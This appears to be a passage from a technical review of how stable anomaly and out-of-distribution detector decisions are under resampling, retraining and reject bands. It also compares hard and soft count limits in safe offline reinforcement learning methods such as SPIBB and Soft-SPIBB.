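A developer with one training sample sees only one count and doesn't know the expected count. In *Quantifying the Confidence of Anomaly Detectors in Their Example-Wise Predictions*, Perini, Vercruyssen and Davis (2020) estimate the stability of a flag from a single training set. Their method, ExCeeD, works with any detector that scores each input and takes its threshold from the training data. The developer states the contamination γ, the share of training inputs expected to be anomalies, and the detector sets the threshold so that a share γ of the training scores are at or above it. A new training sample would move this threshold.

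For an input with score *s* and a training set of *n* inputs, the method has four steps:

1. Count the training inputs that score no higher than *s*. Call this number *t*.
2. Estimate the probability that a newly drawn input would score no higher than *s*, as *p* = (1 + *t*)/(2 + *n*). The added 1 and 2 come from assuming that every value of *p* was equally likely beforehand.
3. Imagine drawing *n* new training inputs, each of which scores no higher than *s* with probability *p*. The detector flags the input if at least *n*(1 − γ) + 1 of them do.
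4. Add up the binomial probabilities of those outcomes, C(*n*, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*), for *i* from *n*(1 − γ) + 1 to *n*. Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* inputs from *n*.

Perini and colleagues call *p* an "outlier probability", but it only measures how extreme the score is, and a completely typical input gets 50%. The useful output is the sum in step 4, which the table shows for 100 training inputs and a contamination of 10%.

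| Training inputs scoring no higher, of 100 | *p* | Current decision | Redrawn samples that flag the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 79% | Accept | 0.2% |
| 85 | 84% | Accept | 4% |
| 90 | 89% | Accept | 35% |
| 91 | 90% | Flag | 48% |
| 95 | 94% | Flag | 93% |
| 100 | 99% | Flag | Nearly 100% |

The inputs in the third and fourth rows are next to each other in the ranking but get opposite decisions. Their estimates of 35% and 48% show that either decision could well be wrong.

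If the training set contains only normal inputs, γ is zero and the threshold is the highest training score. The sum then reduces to *p*^*n*. For an input that scores above the whole training set, this equals ((*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2))^*n*, which approaches 1/*e*, or about 37%, as *n* grows. Because the method uses only ranks, the result is the same whether the input scores slightly above the highest training score or a thousand times higher. The method also treats the estimate of *p* as exact, and averaging over the uncertainty in *p* would give about 50% instead.

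Perini and colleagues tested ExCeeD on 21 datasets with three detectors, one of which uses the *k*-th-neighbour distance. For each combination, they retrained the detector on 1,000 random subsets containing between 20% and 100% of the training data, recorded how often each test input got the same decision, and compared these frequencies with ExCeeD's estimates. ExCeeD had a mean squared error of 0.020, equivalent to a typical gap of about 14 percentage points. Assuming that no decision ever changes gave an error of 0.027, or about 16 percentage points. ExCeeD had the lower error in 52 of the 63 experiments. Its advantage is small on average, probably because most inputs are far from the threshold, where decisions rarely change.

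Ordinary calibration methods did much worse, with errors of 0.18 to 0.24. They estimate whether an input is an anomaly, not whether its flag would stay the same after retraining.

### Refusing to decide

If a flag is unstable, the detector can leave the decision to a person. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Rejection* (Perini and Davis, 2023) does this with a method called RejEx, which refuses only inputs close to the detector's own threshold. The paper distinguishes this from "novelty rejection", in which a model refuses inputs because they are OOD. Many anomalies are OOD, so an anomaly detector that refused all OOD inputs would leave a person to judge much of what it was built to find.

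If *P* is the share of redrawn samples that would flag an input, the input's stability is |2*P* − 1|. This is 1 when every sample gives the same decision and 0 when the samples split evenly. RejEx makes no decision when stability is at most 1 − 2*e*^−*T*, where *T* is a constant of at least 4. With *T* = 4, this happens whenever *P* is between 1.8% and 98.2%, a range that includes the four middle rows of the ExCeeD table.

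Perini and Davis use *T* = 32 in their experiments and say the choice has little impact. At that value, RejEx refuses unless the estimated chance of a different decision is below about 1 in 80 trillion. But the choice does seem to affect the workload. With 1,000 training inputs and a contamination of 10%, the formula refuses about 4% of inputs at *T* = 4 and about 14% at *T* = 32, if new inputs resemble the training data.

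Perini and Davis estimate the refusal rate and give upper bounds on both the rate and the cost. Let *A* be the share of inputs that score low enough to be stably accepted, and 1 − *B* the share that score high enough to be stably flagged. The expected refusal rate is *B* − *A*, which the developer can read off the training ranks. To get an upper bound on the rate that holds with probability 1 − δ, they take the width of an interval of ranks around the threshold and add 2√(ln(2/δ)/(2*n*)). With δ = 5%, this adds 8.6 percentage points for 1,000 training inputs and 2.7 points for 10,000. The bound requires the interval to contain every refused input. In the theorem as printed in the main text, they state only the converse, that RejEx refuses every input in the interval, which looks like a slip.

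The bound on the expected cost per input is

min(γ, *A*) × (cost of a miss) + (1 − *B*) × (cost of a false alarm) + (*B* − *A*) × (cost of a refusal).

The first term holds because misses cannot outnumber either the anomalies or the stable acceptances. The second term assumes every stable flag is false. In the example with 1,000 training inputs and *T* = 32, *A* is about 81% and *B* about 96%. If errors cost 1 and refusals cost 0.1, the bound is about 0.16.

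Flagging nothing would cost only 0.10 in this example. Whenever *A* is larger than γ, the bound is at least as high as the cost of flagging nothing, so it cannot show that the detector is worth using. Perini and Davis call the bound sufficiently strict because the measured cost equals it on some datasets. But the two can be equal only if the detector misses every anomaly and all its stable flags are false, so equality is a sign that the detector is poor on those datasets.

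Perini and Davis got more encouraging results when they ran 12 detectors on 34 datasets, each split into training and test data in five ways, for 2,040 experiments in total. They set the penalty for each error to 1 and the penalty for each refusal to γ, the highest value their framework allows with that error penalty when anomalies are a minority.

| Method | Average cost per input | Inputs refused |
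|---|---|---|
| RejEx | 0.122 | 12.9% |
| Refusal threshold chosen with true training labels | 0.121 | 11.4% |
| Never refusing | About 0.15 | 0% |

Perini and Davis report that RejEx, which sets a refusal threshold without labels, had a 19% lower cost than never refusing. Its average cost was also at least 5% lower than that of each of six other ways to set the threshold without labels, and it had the lowest cost for 9 of the 12 detectors. Knowing the labels would have reduced its cost by less than 1%. The estimated refusal rate was almost identical to the measured rate on most datasets, and the largest gaps were on small datasets of 129 to 240 inputs. In about 5% of experiments, refusing raised the cost because the detector was already highly accurate.

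### How far a score moves

The ExCeeD formula keeps an input's score fixed and lets the threshold vary. Lee and Kang (2026) do the reverse in *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling*. Their detector measures the distance from an image's features to the nearest class average, with a correction for images unusually close to the overall average. They keep the network fixed, resample each class's training images with replacement 200 times, and recompute the score each time. They call the standard deviation of these scores the image's "verdict instability".

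Apart from a term for the correction, the instability is approximately

σ / √*n*,

where *n* is now the number of training images in the nearest class, and σ is the standard deviation of that class's features along the line from the class average to the new image. A different sample of images would move the class average in many directions at once. Movement along the line changes the distance to the new image directly, while a small sideways movement hardly changes it. The class average is a mean of *n* images, so its typical movement along the line is σ/√*n*.

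The chance that a new training sample reverses the decision is about Φ(−gap / instability), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the gap is the distance between the score and the threshold, and the instability is σ/√n for a class with n training images. Suppose σ is 2 and the gap is 0.1. With 400 training images in the class, the instability is 0.1 and the chance of a reversal is 16%. With 25 images, the instability is 0.4 and the chance is 40%. The decisions for two images with the same score can therefore differ greatly in stability if their nearest classes differ in size.

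Lee and Kang compared the full formula with the resampled scores on datasets with 3 to 1,000 classes. The formula explained 82% to 97% of the variation in instability, with no constants fitted to the results. To test the role of class size, they used photographs of seven kinds of skin lesion, with 80 to 4,693 training images each. When they replaced each class's count with the average count, the share of variation the formula explained fell from 92% to 28%.

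Rare lesions might also look different from common ones, so Lee and Kang controlled for this by assigning class sizes at random on ImageNet. The formula again needed the true counts. They also fitted the same classes with 400 images and then with 50. The formula predicts that instability rises by a factor of 2.83, and the median factor was 2.73. The shortfall arises because a new sample can also change which class is nearest.

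The direction in which an image differs from a class matters, as well as the class itself. Dogs, for example, might vary a lot in pose and very little in some other feature. Lee and Kang found that far-OOD images tend to differ from a class along directions in which the class varies little, so σ is small and the score is steady. Neighbour counts are similarly steady: an input with an expected count of 0.1 has no neighbours in about 90% of samples.

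Nine of the eleven OOD scores examined, including the *k*-th-neighbour distance and softmax confidence, tended to be higher for images with lower instability. The two exceptions measure how spread out the training data are near an image. One is the standard deviation of the distances from the image to its neighbours.

Lee and Kang then refused the images with the highest scores, up to half of the total, and measured the average instability of the remaining images. The table shows the change compared with refusing images at random, so a negative figure is an improvement.

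| Score used for refusing | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | Skin lesions, 3 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of neighbour distances | −7.0% | −8.8% | −19.7% |
| Softmax confidence | +2.3% | +1.9% | −6.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | +3.9% | +3.2% | +13.1% |

Rejecting the most distant images makes the remaining scores less stable on average, because it removes some of the steadiest ones. Softmax confidence helps on the skin lesion images, where some classes have many more images than others, because it partly reflects how common each class is.

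These figures measure how much scores move, not how many decisions change. An image with an unstable score still has a secure decision if the score is far enough from the threshold, so a developer can find decisions that might be reversed by comparing that distance with the instability. The results also cover only the instability of the class-average detector. Lee and Kang compared the eleven scores with that instability and did not resample each score separately, so their results do not show how much a *k*-th-neighbour distance would move.

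### Training the network again

Retraining the network on the same data is another source of variation, because training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023), in *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, trained a CIFAR-10 network ten times, changing only the seed. Classification accuracy had a standard deviation of only about 0.3 percentage points, but with house numbers as the OOD images, the AUROC of the *k*-th-neighbour detector differed by 50 points between the best and worst seeds.

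The paper's supplement gives results at a single threshold. If the metric follows the usual convention, these results are the shares of house-number images flagged as out-of-distribution when 5% of in-distribution images are wrongly flagged.

| What changed | Detector | Average caught | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training seed | *k*-th neighbour | 19% | 19 points |
| Training seed | Softmax confidence | 26% | 2 points |
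| Split into training and test images | *k*-th neighbour | 32% | 7 points |
| Selection of house numbers for the test | *k*-th neighbour | 47% | 0.5 points |

The share of house numbers caught by the *k*-th-neighbour detector differed by up to 47 percentage points between seeds, so the decision must have changed for at least 47% of the house numbers between the networks with the highest and lowest shares. Selecting different test images hardly mattered, so using a large test set does not remove the variation due to the seed. Softmax confidence varied much less between seeds, and Szyc and colleagues suggest that seeds alter a network's features more than its boundaries between classes.

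A spread of 50 points seems extreme. The *k*-th-neighbour detector varied less when the OOD images came from CIFAR-100, though it also detected them poorly. *DUO* (2026), which presents a detector based on an image-generating model, reports standard deviations in AUROC of 0.0004 to 0.017 across five seeds, or at most 1.7 points. *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity* (2025) notes that benchmarks average over several seeds because the networks' initial weights are random. Averaging makes comparisons between methods fairer, but an operator usually deploys one network and gets that network's errors.

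Choosing the best seed after seeing the test results makes a detector look better than it is. In *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026), a study of anomaly detection in networks of linked data, reporting the best of three seeds instead of their average raised scores by 2.6 points. Nine of the twelve detectors gained at least 2 points from that choice alone.

*One Model, Many Behaviors* analysed 56 networks trained in different ways and found that results depended as much on the match between detector and network as on the OOD images. Neither the ExCeeD formula nor the verdict instability formula accounts for this variation, so a decision that is stable by either formula may change with a new network. The calibration set, if there is one, adds further variation because the threshold depends on it.

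### Stable decisions can be wrong

A decision is stable if other training samples would repeat it, whether or not it is correct. Suppose a network trained on cats and dogs gives an airplane nearly the same features as an ordinary cat, so that the airplane has 20 neighbours on average. By any human standard, the airplane is far from anything in the training data, but the rule that requires five neighbours would flag it in only about 1 in 60,000 training samples, and RejEx with *T* = 4 would not refer it to a person. A rare but genuine cat that has two neighbours on average gets a false alarm in 95% of samples.

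Collecting more data does not correct the mistakes that come from overlap between ID and OOD scores. Perini, Vercruyssen and Davis prove that, for any fixed score away from the threshold, the ExCeeD estimate approaches either 0 or 1 as the training set grows. In the limit, decisions at these scores are perfectly stable, including the mistaken ones.

Lee and Kang compared how the same scores rank under the two goals. On CIFAR-100, they refused some ID images and counted the classifier's errors on the rest. Averaged over different refusal rates, refusing by softmax confidence left about a third as many errors as refusing at random. Refusing by the spread of neighbour distances left 29% more errors than random refusal, although this score had been the best at removing unstable images. A developer therefore has to decide whether refusals should protect against wrong answers or arbitrary ones.

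### Setting a reject band with labelled data

RejEx creates a reject band, a range of scores for which the system makes no decision. If labelled anomalies are available, a developer can choose the two ends of the band by measuring errors instead of stability. *Risk-Based Thresholding for Reliable Anomaly Detection in Concentrated Solar Power Plants* (Estievenart, Patra and Ben Taieb, 2025) does this for infrared images of solar receivers. An image that scores below the lower threshold counts as normal, and one that scores above the upper threshold counts as anomalous. An expert examines the images in between.

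The method tries many pairs of thresholds on a labelled calibration set and tests whether each pair keeps a chosen risk, such as the false alarm rate, below a limit. Testing many pairs makes it more likely that one passes by chance, so each pair has to meet a stricter standard. With 20 candidate values there are 210 possible pairs, so a total error probability of 5% leaves about 0.02% for each. If no pair passes, the system refers every image to an expert.

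Among the pairs that pass, the method chooses the one with the lowest sum of the miss rate, the false alarm rate and the share of images referred to experts. This sum implicitly weighs experts' time against errors. If 10 of 1,000 images are anomalous, one miss adds 10 percentage points and one referral adds 0.1, so the method would accept up to 100 extra referrals to avoid one miss. A plant with few experts might want to weight referrals differently.

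### One borderline input under four rules

Suppose an input has five neighbours in the current training set and would have four in another, equally good one. Four rules could handle it:

- The hard rule flags inputs with fewer than five neighbours.
- The reject band sends inputs with three to seven neighbours to a person, flags those with fewer and accepts those with more.
- The graded flag reports the Poisson chance of fewer than five neighbours, using the observed count as the expected one. This number describes the stability of the hard flag and is not the probability that the input is OOD.
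- The randomised flag uses the same number as its probability of flagging for counts from three to seven. It always flags lower counts and never flags higher ones.

To estimate the workload, suppose that of every 1,000 inputs, 20 have fewer than three neighbours, 20 have three, 30 have four, 30 have five, 30 have six, 30 have seven, and the other 840 have more. The table's figures for the graded flag are based on a person looking at every input above 40%.

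| Rule | With five neighbours | With four neighbours | Reviews if the system acts on flags alone | Reviews if a person checks every flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard rule | Accept | Flag | 0 | 70 |
| Reject band | Person decides | Person decides | 140 | 160 |
| Graded flag | 44% | 63% | 100 | 100 |
| Randomised flag | Flag with 44% chance | Flag with 63% chance | 0 | About 82 |

Only the reject band is certain to treat the input the same way in both cases, but it also takes the most reviewer time. At five minutes per review, 140 reviews take almost 12 hours. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes the usual way to show this trade-off, plotting the error rate against the share of inputs refused.

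The graded flag changes by 19 percentage points instead of reversing. But the 40% cutoff, which falls between five and six neighbours, only moves the reversal to other inputs. Without a cutoff, a person would have to consider every reported number.

The randomised flag needs no reviews of its own, but it does little to make decisions on this input more consistent. If the system makes a fresh draw each time, the two training sets lead to different decisions 52% of the time, and two runs with the same training set differ 49% of the time. If the system calculates the draw from the input file, the decision changes between the two training sets for only about 19% of such inputs. Randomising can help a rule meet an exact false alarm limit, but it does not make individual decisions more reliable.

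The reject band replaces one threshold with two, and decisions near each still depend on the training sample. An input with an expected count of eight neighbours goes to a person in about 44% of training samples and is accepted in almost all the others. An input with an expected count of three goes to a person in 56% of samples and is automatically flagged in 42%. Switching between review and an automatic decision is less serious than switching between acceptance and a flag. For an input with an expected count of five, two training samples lead to opposite automatic decisions 3% of the time under the band, compared with 49% under the hard rule. Narrowing the band to four and five neighbours would cut reviews from 140 to 60 but raise the rate of opposite decisions from 3% to 20%.

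All these calculations include the time a referral takes, but they are based on the assumption that the person then decides correctly, which is doubtful for difficult inputs. In the wrist study, radiologists missed most of the fractures in the hard cases, so referring those images without also ordering a CT scan would have left many of the errors uncorrected.

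## Hard and soft count limits in learning from recorded decisions

Referring a doubtful case helps only if whoever receives it decides well. In offline reinforcement learning, the fallback is a decision method that people have already used and whose results are on record. Reinforcement learning trains a policy, which gives the probability of choosing each action in each state, to earn as much reward as possible over time. The learner normally tries actions and observes the results, but in the offline version it has only records of an older policy's decisions, because experimenting on a gas turbine or a patient could be dangerous. Each record contains a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state.

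### Why rarely tried actions mislead

The basic method estimates from the records how likely each action is to lead to each next state, and what reward it brings. It then computes the policy that would be best if those estimates were exact. An estimate from one or two records can be badly wrong, and a method that selects actions with high estimates tends to pick ones whose estimates are too high by chance. Suppose an action succeeds half the time and the records contain two attempts. The chance that both succeeded is 25%. With ten such actions, the chance that at least one succeeded both times is 94%, and the basic method would choose that action over a well-tested one that succeeds 70% of the time.

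A state-action pair with few records is therefore the counterpart of an OOD input, and the number of records corresponds to the neighbour count within a radius of zero. The pair can be rare even when the state is familiar. For example, a hospital may have treated thousands of similar patients but given only three of them a particular drug. Unlike a classifier, which has no influence over its inputs, the new policy also affects which pairs occur, so it can favour those whose value is overestimated.

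### A hard limit on the count

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, keep the old policy wherever records are scarce. Their method, SPIBB, works as follows:

1. Count the records of each state-action pair.
2. Mark every pair with fewer than *L* records as uncertain.
3. Estimate the value of each action, meaning the total reward that should follow from it.
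4. In each state, give uncertain actions the same probability as before, and give all the remaining probability to the best of the other actions.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the policy stops changing.

For a given state, let *p*(*a*) be the old policy's probability of choosing action *a*, *q*(*a*) the new policy's probability and *N*(*a*) the number of records. The constraint is

*q*(*a*) = *p*(*a*) whenever *N*(*a*) < *L*.

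Laroche and colleagues prove an upper bound, which holds with high probability, on how much worse the new policy can be than the old one. The bound's main term is proportional to 1/√*L*, so halving that term requires quadrupling the limit *L*.

The first test of SPIBB used a grid of 25 squares, where each move goes in the intended direction 75% of the time. The old policy scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. The experiment was repeated 100,000 times with datasets of 10 to 10,000 recorded journeys. The basic method beat the old policy on average, but its worst 1% of runs were poor, at times even with very large datasets, because the old policy had tried some actions only once or twice. Higher limits made SPIBB more conservative. With limits from 5 to 100, the worst 1% of SPIBB runs averaged about the old policy's score or better, except that low limits gave slightly lower scores with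 datasets of only ten journeys.

A variant lets the new policy lower the probability of an uncertain action but not raise it. This variant has no guarantee, but it usually did better than the original version. The old policy tended to choose good actions, so a low count was some evidence that an action was bad. When Laroche and colleagues collected the records with random actions instead, the original version did slightly better.

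Their last test was a simulated helicopter with nine possible actions. Its position and speed vary continuously, so the exact same state almost never recurs. They therefore replaced the count with a sum over all records of the same action. A record at distance *d* from the current state adds 1 − *d* to the sum, or nothing if *d* is above 1. This makes the neighbour count graded, but SPIBB still applies a hard limit to it. With 10,000 to 30,000 recorded steps, a neural network trained without a limit did much worse than the old policy. A limit of 1 was enough to beat the old policy on average, and a limit of 8 also beat it in the worst 10% of runs.

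### A budget for change

Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, object that SPIBB can change a pair's probability completely or not at all. Their method, Soft-SPIBB, gives each state a budget ε and charges for every change according to how uncertain the action is:

Σ *e*(*a*) × |*q*(*a*) − *p*(*a*)| ≤ ε,

where the sum covers all actions in the state and the error *e*(*a*) is proportional to 1/√*N*(*a*). Under a hard limit of 10, an action with 9 records is frozen and one with 10 is free. Their errors are 0.33 and 0.32 if the constant of proportionality is 1, so Soft-SPIBB charges almost the same for both. An action with no records has an infinite error, and its probability cannot change.

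The next table extends an example by Laroche and colleagues with invented counts. Action A has 4 records, B and C have 25 each, and D has either 9 or 10. The hard limit is 10 and the soft budget is 0.2.

| Action | Estimated value | Old policy | SPIBB, D has 9 | SPIBB, D has 10 | Soft-SPIBB, D has 9 | Soft-SPIBB, D has 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| B | 2 | 40% | 0% | 0% | 2.5% | 1.3% |
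| C | 3 | 30% | 70% | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| D | 4 | 20% | 20% | 90% | 57.5% | 58.7% |

One more record of D raises D's probability from 20% to 90% under the hard rule, but by only about one percentage point under the soft rule. The soft rule uses its budget on the changes that add the most value per unit of budget. When D has 9 records, moving probability from B to D uses 0.2 + 0.33 = 0.53 units of budget per unit of probability, so a budget of 0.2 allows a move of 37.5 percentage points. Soft-SPIBB therefore moves more probability than SPIBB just below the limit and less just above it.

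SPIBB is a special case of the soft constraint, in which the error is infinite for actions with counts below the limit and ε/2 for those above it. The probabilities of the low-count actions then cannot change. The others can change freely, because the absolute changes in a state's action probabilities add up to at most 2, and multiplying by ε/2 gives at most ε.

Linear programming finds the best policy within the budget. Nadjahi and colleagues give a faster approximation, which takes probability from the worst action first and moves it to the action that gains the most value per unit of error. When D has 9 records, the approximation reaches an average estimated value of 3.23, compared with 3.35 for the exact solution and 2.6 for the old policy. In their experiments, the exact and approximate versions performed about equally well.

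### The hard and soft limits compared

Nadjahi and colleagues compared the two limits on the helicopter task, using a narrower graded count that ignores records more than 0.2 away. Each cell gives the mean score, then the average of the worst 10% of runs.

| Policy | 1,000 recorded steps | 3,000 steps | 6,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 2.30, 1.59 | 2.30, 1.59 | 2.30, 1.59 | 2.30, 1.59 |
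| Neural network without a limit | −0.91, −1.00 | −0.72, −1.00 | 0.07, −1.00 | 0.22, −1.00 |
| SPIBB | 2.74, 1.91 | 3.19, 2.37 | 3.30, 2.41 | 3.39, 2.46 |
| Soft-SPIBB | 2.72, 1.88 | 3.23, 2.38 | 3.39, 2.54 | 3.61, 2.69 |

Having some limit matters far more than whether it is hard or soft. With 10,000 steps, SPIBB improves the mean by 1.09 points over the old policy and Soft-SPIBB improves it by 1.31. With 1,000 steps, the hard limit does slightly better. The smallest differences could be due to chance, because the 300 training runs for each dataset size used only 20 datasets, with 15 runs on each. The table shows each method at its best setting, which developers would not know if they could not test policies in the real environment. Soft-SPIBB was less sensitive to its setting, a practical advantage that the table does not show.

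The other test used more than 100,000 randomly generated environments with 50 states and four actions, and datasets of 10 to 2,000 journeys. When the old policy was close to optimal, the approximate version of Soft-SPIBB beat SPIBB on average and in the worst 1% of runs. The basic method had a higher average than either, but its worst runs did much worse than the old policy. The worst 0.1% of Soft-SPIBB's runs did slightly worse than the old policy only when that policy was very good and the dataset had fewer than 20 journeys.

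### Where the safety proof fails

Nadjahi and colleagues also claimed that Soft-SPIBB was provably safe, but *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches on Discrete Markov Decision Processes* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) showed that the claim does not hold.

The proof assumes that uncertainty does not grow too quickly from one step to the next. On average, the error of the next state-action pair must be less than 1/γ times the error of the current one, where γ is the discount factor, the weight of a reward that arrives one step later. If γ is 0.95, the error can grow by at most about 5% per step.

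In a counterexample from Scholl and colleagues, a starting state has one action, which leads to one of *n* end states with equal probability. Suppose *n* is 4 and the dataset has 100 records of the starting state, split evenly among the end states. The error doubles from 1/√100 = 0.1 at the start to 1/√25 = 0.2 at the next step. In general, it grows by a factor of √*n* if the split is even and by more if it is uneven. Two end states are enough to break the assumption for any γ above about 0.71.

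Ordinary environments also violate the assumption, because records are spread more thinly where one action can lead to several states. When γ was above 0.6, Scholl and colleagues found no old policy and dataset that satisfied the assumption for every pair in the random environments that Nadjahi and colleagues had used. The proof fails without the assumption, but this doesn't show that Soft-SPIBB performs badly, and the experimental results still stand.

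### A repaired guarantee

Nadjahi and colleagues had another theorem that doesn't need this assumption, but it covers only policies with a property that Soft-SPIBB does not enforce. Scholl and colleagues correct the theorem and add the property as a constraint. For each pair, they average the total rewards that followed it in the records, and call this average *R*(*a*). Their method, Adv-Soft-SPIBB, keeps the budget and also requires, in every state,

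Σ *R*(*a*) × *q*(*a*) ≥ Σ *R*(*a*) × *p*(*a*).

In other words, the new policy must look at least as good as the old one when judged by the recorded results. The guarantee then follows in four steps:

1. The difference in value between the two policies is a sum over the states that the new policy visits. Each state contributes the true value of every action under the old policy, multiplied by the change in that action's probability.
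2. The true value of an action equals *R*(*a*) plus an estimation error. The new constraint ensures that the part with *R*(*a*) is never negative.
3. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimation error is at most *e*(*a*) × *G* for every pair, where *G* is the largest possible total reward. The budget therefore limits the loss at each visit to ε*G*.
4. The discounted number of visits is 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). The new policy is therefore worse than the old one by at most ε*G*/(1 − γ).

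The theorem requires the recorded totals for each pair to be independent. Independence is doubtful when one long journey visits the same pair repeatedly, because the totals then share many later rewards.

A longer version, *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022), tests how useful the guarantee is. It uses a simulation called Wet Chicken, with 25 positions and five actions, in which a boat must stay close to a waterfall without going over it. The old policy scored 29.5 and the best possible policy 43.1. With a γ of 0.95, a *G* of 40 and a budget of 0.01, the greatest possible loss is 0.01 × 40/0.05 = 8, so the new policy should score at least 21.5. Choosing actions at random scores 20.7, so even this guarantee rules out little.

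The small budget also slows improvement. The table shows the average score of the worst 1% of 10,000 runs for two error formulas.

| Recorded steps | Error from the count alone | Error from the count and the variance of rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29.6 | 29.6 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 |

A million steps gives an average of 8,000 records per pair, but the count-based formula still lets the new policy move only about 10 percentage points of probability between two actions with that many records each. The score did not fall below the guaranteed minimum in any run, which suggests that the bound is looser than necessary.

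SPIBB's own proof remains valid but is even less practical. In this simulation, a limit of 7 records per pair performed best, but Scholl and colleagues calculate that guaranteeing a loss of at most 8 would require a limit of 1,832,114. They appear to have used a δ of 0.95 instead of the stated 0.05, for which the formula gives about 2.07 million.

### The variant that performed best

Scholl and colleagues also tried a heuristic, Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, that charges only for increases in probability:

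Σ *e*(*a*) × max(0, *q*(*a*) − *p*(*a*)) ≤ ε.

This heuristic lets a policy abandon an uncertain action freely, as does the SPIBB variant that may lower but not raise such an action's probability. In 10,000 trials each on Wet Chicken and the random environments, the heuristic had the best average performance of all the SPIBB and Soft-SPIBB methods, and also the best performance in the worst 1% of trials. The two hard versions generally came last in this group, and Adv-Soft-SPIBB performed almost as well as the original soft method.

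The heuristic has no safety proof. Adv-Soft-SPIBB has a safety guarantee, but it was empty in these comparisons because Scholl and colleagues tuned every method for performance and set δ to 1, which makes the guaranteed probability zero. The evidence that soft limits beat hard ones is therefore experimental and comes from small simulations.

Methods outside this group sometimes did better. One of them subtracts a penalty from the reward of rarely tried actions. It performed better on average on both benchmarks, but had worse results in its worst 1% of runs, especially with little data.

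Recent work still uses the hard limit as a reference point. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) and *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both describe SPIBB as keeping the old policy where data are scarce. Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025), in *Deep SPI*, note that existing guarantees mostly concern offline problems with separately listed states. They extend the theory to neural networks that learn while acting, by restricting each update to a neighbourhood of the current policy. On a benchmark of 57 Atari games, their method matched or exceeded strong existing methods.

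### What carries over to flagging inputs

An OOD detector could use the same error term. If its response depended on 1/√count instead of a fixed limit, it would treat inputs with 9 and 10 neighbours almost the same, and random variation in counts between training samples would matter less. This requires a response that can vary by degrees. For example, a system that recommends a drug dose could move part of the way from a standard dose to the model's recommendation, depending on how many similar patients it has seen. This would not work for a system that must either show a diagnosis or withhold it.

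Soft-SPIBB grades its response only at the level of the policy. Each decision is still a random draw, so the method can treat identical cases differently, as a randomised flag does.

The fallback is harder to transfer. SPIBB can keep the old policy's probabilities because it knows them or, as *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* points out, can estimate them from the records. Keeping them preserves performance that the operator has already accepted. An image classifier that flags an unfamiliar X-ray often has no older system to return to. Even in reinforcement learning, the fallback is only as safe as the old policy, and the guarantees assume that the environment has not changed since the records were made. If it has, estimates for a state-action pair with thousands of records can be as wrong as those for a pair with two.

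The error term measures how far an estimate might be wrong because of limited data, not the probability that a pair is OOD. An action with highly variable results needs more records than one that always has the same result, but a count doesn't reflect this difference. The formula that includes the variance of rewards corrects for this, much as label variation adds information to a neighbour count.

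These experiments give no false alarm or miss rates, because no pair has a true label of ID or OOD. Keeping the old policy where a change would have helped corresponds to a false alarm, and making a change based on a bad estimate corresponds to a miss. Both errors affect the total reward, so a developer can use it to compare hard and soft limits without deciding which pairs were unfamiliar.
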